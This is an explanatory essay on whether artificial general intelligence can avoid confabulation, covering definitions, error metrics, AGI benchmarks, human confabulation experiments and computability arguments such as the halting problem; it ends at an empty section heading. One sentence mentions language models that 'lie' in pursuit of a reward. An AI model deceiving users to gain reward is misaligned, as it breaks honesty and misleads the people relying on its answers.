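# Whether artificial general intelligence can avoid confabulation, and what reliability it would require

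## What is confabulation, and what would it mean for a machine to avoid it?

Confabulation means stating something false as if it were known. The word comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients with severe memory loss who fill the gaps with invented memories and believe them. Writers on artificial intelligence also use it when large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text that is false. Most of the technical literature calls this "hallucination". Whether engineers can remove the fault matters a great deal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, because such a system would have to deal with questions its builders did not foresee.

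*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of confabulation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of the paper's lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, and none of the replies expressed doubt.

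Later models had the same problem. In November 2025 the same group asked three popular chatbots what the acronym PGGB stands for, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three answered wrongly. One gave a piece of statistical jargon, one an investment fund and one "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Confabulation and other errors

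A confabulation is a false statement presented as knowledge without adequate basis. The phrase "presented as knowledge" excludes fiction, so if a user asks a model to invent a birthday for a character in a novel, the model is not confabulating when it does so.

Lying differs from confabulation because a liar knows the true answer, or thinks they do, and gives another to mislead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes confabulation from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and from cases in which it is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong. A model that repeats a popular misconception has a basis for its statement, though a bad one. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model misinformed.

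Outdated knowledge is closely related to confabulation. A model's training text stops at some date, so a model that names last year's champion may be repeating something that was true at that date. But if the training text contains nothing about this year's champion and the model produces a name anyway, the name has no basis. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) treats gaps of this sort as one cause of confabulation.

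Some errors come from faulty reasoning rather than missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They count this as a hallucination too, although the question contained the word itself. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Such steps can't recover a person's birthday if it appears nowhere in the training text.

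These distinctions matter because proving that a machine must sometimes be wrong does not prove that it must confabulate, and fixing its reasoning errors may not help when it lacks the relevant facts.

Researchers define confabulation in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in a particular run. They give the example of a model that names the target of the drug Sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if the answer stays wrong, with no expression of doubt, under every rewording, instruction and setting they try. If some variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which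 people answer with "two" even when they know it was Noah. By their test the Sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model answers correctly on some runs. The broader description covers both kinds of error, and it suits the question of avoidance better because in either case the user receives a falsehood without warning.

### Why not "hallucination"?

Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that "hallucination" is the wrong word because it means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. "Confabulation" describes making up details without implying consciousness, though they concede that the word is less vivid and less widely understood. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* that talk of hallucination also excuses developers from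 responsibility, because it makes a predictable engineering failure look like the quirk of an emerging mind. NIST, the US standards agency, made "confabulation" its official term in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with "hallucination" as the colloquial one.

The case for "confabulation" over "hallucination" is decent but not overwhelming. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the uses of confabulated output, points out that both words are psychiatric analogies that liken machines to people. "Hallucination" may also suit some systems better. De Boer and colleagues keep it for speech-recognition programs, which take in a signal and sometimes transcribe words nobody spoke.

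### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, developers run a vast body of text through it. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, whose output approximates the statistical distribution of its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels for true and false. A large base model rarely misspells because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern determines an obscure person's birthday, so the model can only spread probability over plausible dates.

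Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by grading its answers and making answers like the well-graded ones more probable. The model treats a question as the start of a text and extends it. It computes probabilities for the next token, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each token is drawn at random, asking the same question several times can produce three different dates. Many systems also generate a stretch of reasoning first, or search the web and add the results to the text. "I don't know" is another possible continuation, and training determines how probable it is. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time. Marwala's claim that language models lack an inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know" may be a fair description of their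 design, but it is a poor predictor of their behaviour.

### Terms for measuring it

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* provides for it by sorting responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Suppose that a system meets N questions, and gives C correct answers, W wrong ones and A abstentions, so that C + W + A = N. Two quantities follow:

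- Coverage is the share of questions that get a definite answer, (C + W) / N.
- The error rate when answering is the share of definite answers that are false, W / (C + W).

Published error rates are often W divided by N instead, and the difference can be large. OpenAI reports a 26% error rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, or 26 wrong answers per 100 questions. But the model gave definite answers to only 48 of every 100 questions, so 54% of those answers were false. Other published figures are harder to interpret because they do not separate falsehoods from admissions of ignorance. Kim and colleagues examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four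 had done so in their own work.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true, just as it rains on about 80% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. A system can be calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A calibrated system with no information about Kalai's birthday would give any date it named a confidence of 1 in 365. It could still state a wrong date, but its low confidence would give it a reason to abstain.

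Šekrst's *Chinese Chat Room* adopts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of a reliable process as one that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. That proportion depends on which questions are asked. Language models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which recur constantly in their training text, but they do badly on one-off details. A usable definition therefore has to treat reliability as the tendency to give correct results repeatedly, under stated conditions and over a stated range of cases.

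How far such a range extends depends on the world in which the system works. In a closed world, the cases the system meets in use follow the same distribution as its training data. In an open world, nobody fixes the tasks in advance, and future cases may not resemble the training data. (In logic, the "closed world assumption" is a different idea, the rule that whatever a database does not list is false.) Safeguards, as well as answers, can become less reliable outside a closed world. Farquhar and colleagues tested a detector that had learned from examples to predict when a model's answer was wrong, and it performed worse on questions from a different dataset than those examples.

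### Three standards of avoidance

People who ask whether a machine could avoid confabulation may have quite different achievements in mind.

1. *Full correctness*: the system gives a correct definite answer to every question.
2. *No false answers*: the system never gives a false definite answer, but it may abstain.
3. *Bounded error*: the system's false answers are rarer than a stated rate, over a stated range of cases.

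All three count every false answer, whatever its cause, because a user who acts on a wrong date is harmed equally whether the system invented it or made a slip. In this respect they are stricter than a requirement only to avoid confabulation.

The table shows results for several systems on 100 questions each. The two rows for OpenAI's models use its published SimpleQA percentages, and the other rows are made up for illustration. Bounded error here means fewer than 5% of definite answers are false.

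| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error rate when answering | Standards met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answerer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | All three |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | Undefined | No false answers |
| Fixed database and calculator | 3 | 0 | 97 | 3% | 0% | No false answers; bounded error |
| Careful expert system | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% | Bounded error |
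| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 48% | 54% | None |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% | 76% | None |

The system that always abstains never makes a false statement, but it fails full correctness on every question and is useless. The database with a calculator is hardly better. Kalai and colleagues describe it as a system that answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Anyone could build it, and it would never err as long as its entries were right. "No false answers" is therefore attainable, but the standard doesn't set a minimum share of questions a system must answer. Anyone who claims that a general intelligence could meet the standard has to supply that minimum. Most people would rather have the careful expert system, even though it gives two false answers in 100 questions.

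A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24 to 22, even though o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers. Whether that ranking is unreasonable depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

Full correctness has a different weakness as a standard. Some questions can't be settled with any available information, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and a machine that fails on those has not necessarily done anything wrong. A well-known argument that hallucination is inevitable uses a standard very close to this one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) reports that the argument assumes a single correct output for every input and counts any mismatch as a hallucination. On that definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination wherever the correct output is something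 else. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first denies that a model can always be correct and the second holds that it can avoid giving false answers.

The standards also require different kinds of evidence. One false answer refutes the claim that a system gives no false answers, but no number of correct answers can prove it. Proof requires an argument from how the system works. Testing can support a claim of bounded error, but only for questions like those in the test. That restriction matters little in a closed world, but in an open one somebody has to specify in advance which questions the claim covers.

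## Does general intelligence require reliability by definition?

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". He was responding to OpenAI's newly released model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Astra still hallucinated, at a rate of 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests and 51% in tests by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether such rates disqualify a system depends on what people mean by AGI.

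Some people define AGI by its reliability. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes the view that AGI is "the point where you can trust the output without checking". OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work. That definition contains no separate condition on errors, so a system could meet it and still confabulate.

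More data on error rates won't settle this kind of disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, only those based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on a profile of human abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. We can still ask whether a given definition treats reliability coherently and whether people would satisfy it.

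### A score with four points for not confabulating

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats avoiding confabulation as part of general intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it measures those abilities with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The tasks follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

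Hendrycks and colleagues score AI models out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten domains, including mathematics, visual processing and speed. In long-term memory retrieval, six points are for fluency, such as naming many round objects in a minute, and four are for not confabulating. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, but both got 0 of the 4 points for not confabulating. As of August 2026, their website listed no newer model.

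To earn the four points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, with web search and other tools switched off. If the rate counts wrong answers among all 4,326 questions, the limit is 216. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the definition's 33 authors, puts GPT-5's rate at over 30% of questions, or about 1,300 wrong answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also give sample questions with false premises, which SimpleQA doesn't have. One asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, though he never fought there. Another sample question asks for Hendrycks's birthday, to be given only if the model knows it. Kalai and colleagues used a similar question.

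This standard limits the error rate, but it has a loophole because Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify the denominator. Suppose the rate counts wrong answers among all questions, as Khoja and Hiscott's figure does. A system that attempted 10 questions in every 100 and got 4 of them wrong would then pass with a rate of 4%, although 40% of its definite answers were false. A system that always replied "I don't know" would also pass. It would lose points elsewhere, including on general knowledge, but full marks on this item don't show that a system's definite answers can be trusted.

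The pass mark for confabulation also isn't directly tied to human performance. A system must stay under 5% whatever an adult would score, whereas on each kind of fluency it must do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult.

### Can a critical ability be worth four points?

Hendrycks and colleagues call the ability to avoid confabulation "critical". In their framework only a score of 100 signifies AGI, so a system has to pass every item, however few points it carries. A system that failed only the confabulation item would score 96 and would not qualify. They also name hallucination among the barriers that researchers still have to overcome.

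The small weight matters when people treat a high score as close enough to general intelligence. Khoja does this when he forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could score above 95 with no points for avoiding confabulation.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up points in the first place, because addition lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. The proposed alternative uses the generalised mean. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, each out of 100, then

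M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the total further. At p = 0 the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, replaces the formula, and at p = −1 M(p) is the harmonic mean. As p approaches minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (the total Fourati used for it) to 24.

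These falls come mostly from domains in which the models scored zero, such as GPT-5's long-term memory storage. The penalty for confabulation barely changes. A system that loses only the four points scores 100 in nine domains and 60 in memory retrieval, so its geometric mean is 100 × 0.6^(1/10), or about 95. The table gives the same system's total under several rules.

| Rule for combining the scores | Total for a system that fails only on confabulation |
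|---|---|
| Sum of points (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 96 |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains | 95.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the ten domains | 93.8 |
| Fourati's average over p | about 95 |
| Lowest domain | 60 |

Only the result under the last rule changes much, and even there the system gets 60 for its fluency. If confabulation were a separate domain, the same system would score zero in it, which would make the geometric mean zero. The result therefore depends on how the domains are divided, which is a poor guide to whether an ability is essential. A minimum score for each essential ability would express the idea more directly, and a required score of 100 already sets such a minimum.

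Some evidence suggests that avoiding confabulation is less of a bottleneck than the word "critical" implies. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, even though it readily invented obscure facts and got no marks for avoiding confabulation. Memory storage is a better candidate for a bottleneck, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as their example when they warn that a total score can hide critical failures. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

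Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also rejects equal weights and suggests giving more weight to abilities more central to human intelligence. But the paper's example weights give memory retrieval 7% instead of 10%. If the confabulation item kept its share of that domain, it would be worth 2.8 points, and the system in the table would score 97.2.

Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once, and a single test can't distinguish a lasting ability from a lucky or fragile performance. A model might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow. Reynolds argues that general intelligence consists of a set of abilities and whatever keeps them stable when conditions change. One proposed measure is whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when the whole battery of tests is repeated under altered conditions.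 Another is whether it makes mistakes less often when it gets several attempts and a chance to correct itself.

On this account, a system that gives a different birthday each time it is asked has a defect in its intelligence as well as in its knowledge. But a stable answer can still be false, as when a model gives the same wrong birthday every time.

### Hassabis on obvious mistakes

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued for several years that an AGI would have to be consistent. He proposed a rough test at Google's I/O conference on 20 May 2025, where he also discussed when AGI might arrive (Axios, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). VentureBeat quotes him as saying that it should take "a couple of months for maybe a team of experts to find a hole" in such a system, by which he meant an obvious hole. One person could find such a hole in the systems of the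 time within minutes.

After the release of GPT-5 that August, Hassabis told the All-In podcast that chatbots still made simple mistakes in high-school maths and counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way. "That shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system," he said, according to Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is ‘Nonsense’*. In January 2026 he told a Davos audience that AGI means all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, he said that a human mathematician would not solve Olympiad problems and then fail at elementary ones because the wording had changed.

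None of this requires an AGI to be free of error. Hassabis accepts in the same conversation that no finite system can be optimised for every task. His test concerns how easily people can find a mistake that ought not to be there. Suppose five experts each ask a system 100 questions a day for 40 working days, or 20,000 questions in all. If they typically need that long to find one obvious mistake, such mistakes occur about once in 20,000 questions. If one person finds a mistake within ten questions, the rate they have seen is about one in ten. The comparison is crude, because experts look for weak points and don't ask questions at random, but it shows that a system would need a very low rate of obvious mistakes to pass the test.

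The best reason to care about that kind of error is that it casts doubt on the system's successes. If a system proves a hard theorem and then miscounts the letters in a word, its success with the theorem may not come from a general ability to reason, and nobody can predict where it will fail next. This argument applies well to faulty reasoning but less clearly to missing facts. Not knowing a stranger's birthday doesn't show a lack of intelligence, but inventing one may, because a capable mind should notice that it has no basis for an answer.

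Recent systems can be highly capable without being reliable. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but still confabulated about facts. Hassabis's human benchmark is also a little idealised. People fall for the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even when they know the story is about Noah. A questioner can expose that weakness in a few seconds.

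### Error as part of intelligence

Mistakes are a normal part of intelligence as Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines it. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he describes intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite processing power and must respond in real time and accept tasks and information that its designers did not plan for. A pocket calculator almost never gives a wrong sum, but it doesn't qualify as intelligent because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs from the start.

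Adapting means using past experience to deal with new situations, and that experience can be a poor guide. A system that adapts will therefore sometimes be wrong however well it reasons, as Bowen Xu has argued for language models in an open world. Often it can't avoid this risk by abstaining. A driver who reaches a junction has to act without knowing all the facts, and stopping can also be a mistake.

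Wang's own reasoning program, NARS, shows what a machine can do about this. It attaches two numbers to a belief. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement, and w⁺ of them support it, then

- its frequency is w⁺ / w, and
- its confidence is w / (w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1.

After seeing ten swans, all white, the program assigns the statement "swans are white" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the eleventh swan is black, the frequency falls to 10/11 and the confidence rises slightly, to 11/12. Confidence grows with evidence but never reaches 1, so the program can always revise its conclusions.

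The example also shows why Wang's definition doesn't excuse confabulation. Before the black swan appeared, the belief that all swans are white was false, but it rested on evidence, and the program kept track of how much. For the birthday of an unknown person, the amount of evidence, w, is zero, and so is the confidence. A system that announced 3 July as a fact would be ignoring its lack of knowledge, which is a poor way to adapt to it. Wang's definition therefore rules out full correctness as a requirement for intelligence but still allows a ban on assertions made without evidence.

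Wang's definition of intelligence describes a way of working but sets no level of performance, which is a drawback in a definition of AGI. A system could meet it and still be much worse than people at nearly everything. Judging when a machine has caught up with people takes a further standard, and that standard may require reliability.

### Reliable on which tasks?

Any such standard has to name the tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that AGI has no meaning at all until somebody does. A claim that a system is generally intelligent must specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. One of the paper's formulas makes the place of reliability explicit. A system reaches the performance level θ with tolerance δ if

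P(performance on a task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability when someone draws a task from the stated distribution. The number δ is the share of tasks on which the system may fall short. A definition that leaves it out hasn't said how reliable an AGI must be, and one that sets it to zero has asked for no failures at all, apart from tasks that have no chance of coming up.

Majumdar also argues that general intelligence in this sense is fragile, because a system can lose it after a very small change in the distribution. If δ is 1%, a system that fails on tasks making up 0.5% of the distribution qualifies as generally intelligent. If those tasks come to make up 1.1%, it no longer qualifies, even though the system hasn't changed.

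How alarming this is depends on how one measures a small change. If it is measured by how much probability moves from some tasks to others, the system in the example is safe against any change smaller than its margin of 0.5 percentage points. But if it is measured by how different the new tasks are from the old ones, a slight rewording counts as a tiny change, and it may turn a large share of the questions from ones the system can answer into ones it can't. Hassabis complains about this kind of failure, and a margin in the average score doesn't protect against it.

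The relativity argument still allows reliability as a requirement, since engineers state the reliability of a bridge or a battery for particular loads and temperatures. But it does undermine a definition that demands reliability "across the board" without specifying the conditions. Majumdar applies the argument to people as well. Human competence is adapted to a narrow range of surroundings and cultures, and people fail at large sums that are trivial for machines, so on this view humans aren't general in any formal sense either.

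### The argument from people

Most writers on the subject, though, treat people as the standard example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues base their tests on human abilities, and Hassabis calls the human brain the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. If people confabulate, a definition based on them can't require that a machine never do so.

The oldest evidence comes from memory disorders. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B1, may say they took a business trip yesterday when they have been in hospital for weeks. Michael Kopelman's *Two types of confabulation* (1987) distinguished such spontaneous stories from the false answers patients give when someone tests their memory. Healthy people who tried to recall a story after a long delay made errors similar to those false answers. Kopelman suggested that this milder form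 of confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory.

Another group of cases comes from patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In such a patient, each half sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half. They asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His right hand, controlled by the left half, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He showed no sign of doubt, although the half of his brain that was speaking had never seen the snow scene.

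P.S. is a single patient, and someone could reply that patients with damaged brains have lost part of their general intelligence. The studies of healthy people therefore matter more to the argument.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling more than we can know* (1977), describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position had a strong influence. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, and mistake it for a report of what went on in their own minds.

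Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further and had people defend choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include those they later said they had suspected. Many of the others explained a preference they had never expressed, sometimes citing details found only in the wrong photograph. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none.

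Healthy people also confabulate about things other than their own motives. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read students lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", but left out the obvious linking word, in this case "sleep". In their first experiment, students recalling a list wrote down the missing word about 40% of the time.

Healthy adults sometimes state falsehoods as if they knew them, without intending to deceive. So if AGI means a system that matches people, it can't be true that AGI must never confabulate. Anyone defending that claim would have to say that people are not generally intelligent, as Majumdar does for formal reasons, and would then need another standard for general intelligence. Some proofs about the limits of AI use a much stricter standard for human-level reasoning than people ordinarily meet, but that standard is stipulated for the purpose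 of the proof.

The evidence does not show that current machines are as reliable as people. The experimenters chose conditions that would produce false reports, so a rate of 40% for lists designed to mislead is a poor guide to how often people confabulate in a normal day. People also confabulate mainly about the reasons for their own behaviour and the details of their own past. Nearly everyone asked for a stranger's birthday says that they don't know it. Khoja and Hiscott judged in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models were approaching human rates of confabulation but had not yet matched them, and that GPT-5 was much further off.

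The requirement that an AGI be about as reliable as people therefore still holds, but it needs a comparison group. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, who knows little about most subjects and usually realises it. Hassabis wants a system to match the best human performance in every field, which means comparing it with a chemist on chemistry and a lawyer on law. This standard is harder to meet because experts attempt many more of the questions in their own fields and make fewer mistakes.

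### General, useful and safe

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "general", "useful" and "safe" as one property. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish generality from economic value, pointing out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A system could reach that figure while confabulating a good deal if customers valued the rest of its work enough.

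How much unreliability a user can tolerate depends mostly on how long it takes to check the answers. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and the system answers instantly. The user spends c minutes checking the answer and redoes the task by hand if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong with probability e, the average time is c + 60e minutes, so the system saves time when e is below (60 − c)/60. If checking takes ten minutes, the system saves time even when 80% of its answers are wrong, but if checking takes 55 minutes, it has to be right more than 11 times out of 12. This assumes the check catches every error, which is reasonable for a computer program checking a proof but optimistic for a tired person reading a long report.

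Looking up an answer also doesn't make a model less useful, just as a librarian is no less useful for looking up a date. Someone who needs the right date has no reason to care whether the model remembered it or found it. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search because they regard it as a workaround that hides a weak memory, which makes sense for measuring memory but not for measuring usefulness.

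People are generally intelligent, but hospitals still have a second nurse check the dose of certain dangerous drugs. The need for this check doesn't mean that nurses lack general intelligence. Where errors can kill, it is sensible to demand answers that can be trusted without checking, because safety depends on what happens when nobody catches a mistake. But that demand is separate from generality, and a simple dose calculator may come closer to meeting it than any person does.

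## Do the limits of computation make false answers unavoidable?

In February 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing. Near the end he considered an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. In the 1930s he and other logicians had shown that, for certain formal systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician can keep looking for new methods of proof and ought to succeed in the end.

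Turing replied with a plea for "fair play" (*The Essential Turing*, 2004). He said that engineers could let the machine give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on how intelligent a machine can be if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

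A machine that can't always answer correctly must sometimes either stay silent or make a mistake. The theorems people cite to show that confabulation is inevitable differ mainly in whether they allow the machine to stay silent.

### The halting problem

The halting problem, which grew out of a paper Turing published in 1936, is the standard example of a problem that no machine can fully solve. The problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for a program that prints one word and ends, but very hard for some others. A program that searches for positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ will run forever, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it does.

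Suppose that someone builds a system, H, that answers Yes or No to every question of this kind. H is computable, which means that it is itself a program and always finishes. We can then show that H must give a false answer:

1. Write a program, D, that takes the text of any program P as its input.
2. D uses H to answer the question "Does P halt when its input is its own text?"
3. If H answers Yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers No, D stops.
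4. Now run D on its own text. If H answers Yes, D loops forever, so the answer Yes is false. If H answers No, D stops, so the answer No is false.

Correcting that one answer doesn't help, because the corrected system is a new program and the same steps produce a new D that it gets wrong. H must give infinitely many false answers. If it gave only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which the proof shows is impossible.

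The argument applies to any program H, whether it is a language model, a set of hand-written rules, or a language model with a calculator and a database. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) treats the result as standard background and states more generally that if no program can compute which cases are true, any program that must answer Yes or No to all of them will get some wrong.

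This rules out full correctness for any system whose tasks include all halting questions. It also rules out avoiding all false answers, unless the system is allowed to abstain. Bounded error is still possible, because the questions on which H fails may hardly ever come up.

### A world built to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) presents the best-known argument that nobody can eliminate hallucination. The argument is meant to apply beyond questions that people rarely ask a chatbot, such as whether a program will halt. The paper replaces the real world with a "formal world", a function f that assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every possible input string s. It defines a language model as any program that returns an output for every input. The model learns from a series of examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, and every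 stage of training produces a new version of the model.

By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates with respect to f if every version of it, however long its training, gives an output other than f(s) for at least one input s. A version therefore fails if it gets even one of infinitely many inputs wrong. But the model does not count as hallucinating if some version is perfect, whatever mistakes earlier versions made.

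The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It begins with a list of the models, with each stage of training counted as a separate model, and a numbered list of the possible inputs. The table shows the start of both lists, with made-up whole numbers as the outputs.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
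|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 7 | **9** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | **6** |
| Correct output under rule A | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Correct output under rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rule A adds one to each number on the diagonal, shown in bold. Model 0 then fails on input 0, where it gives 4 and the correct output is 5. Model 1 is right about input 0 but fails on input 1. Every model on the list fails at least once, where its row crosses the diagonal.

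Rule B makes the models fail more often. For input 2, for example, it picks the smallest number, counting from 0, that none of models 0, 1 and 2 gave. Model 0 is therefore wrong about every input, model 1 about every input from 1 onwards, and so on, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

The list can be infinite as long as a program can generate it. For example, it can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which according to Xu and colleagues covers all existing language models. A list can also contain just one model, so for any computable model there is a world in which it goes wrong infinitely often. In each of these worlds, unlike in the halting problem, some program gets every answer right, but that program isn't on the list.

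Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real language models, whatever their design, training or instructions, and that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. Cossio infers that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, not eliminate it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that using a second model to correct the first can't eliminate hallucination either, because the theorem also applies to the second model.

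### Does the theorem apply to the real world?

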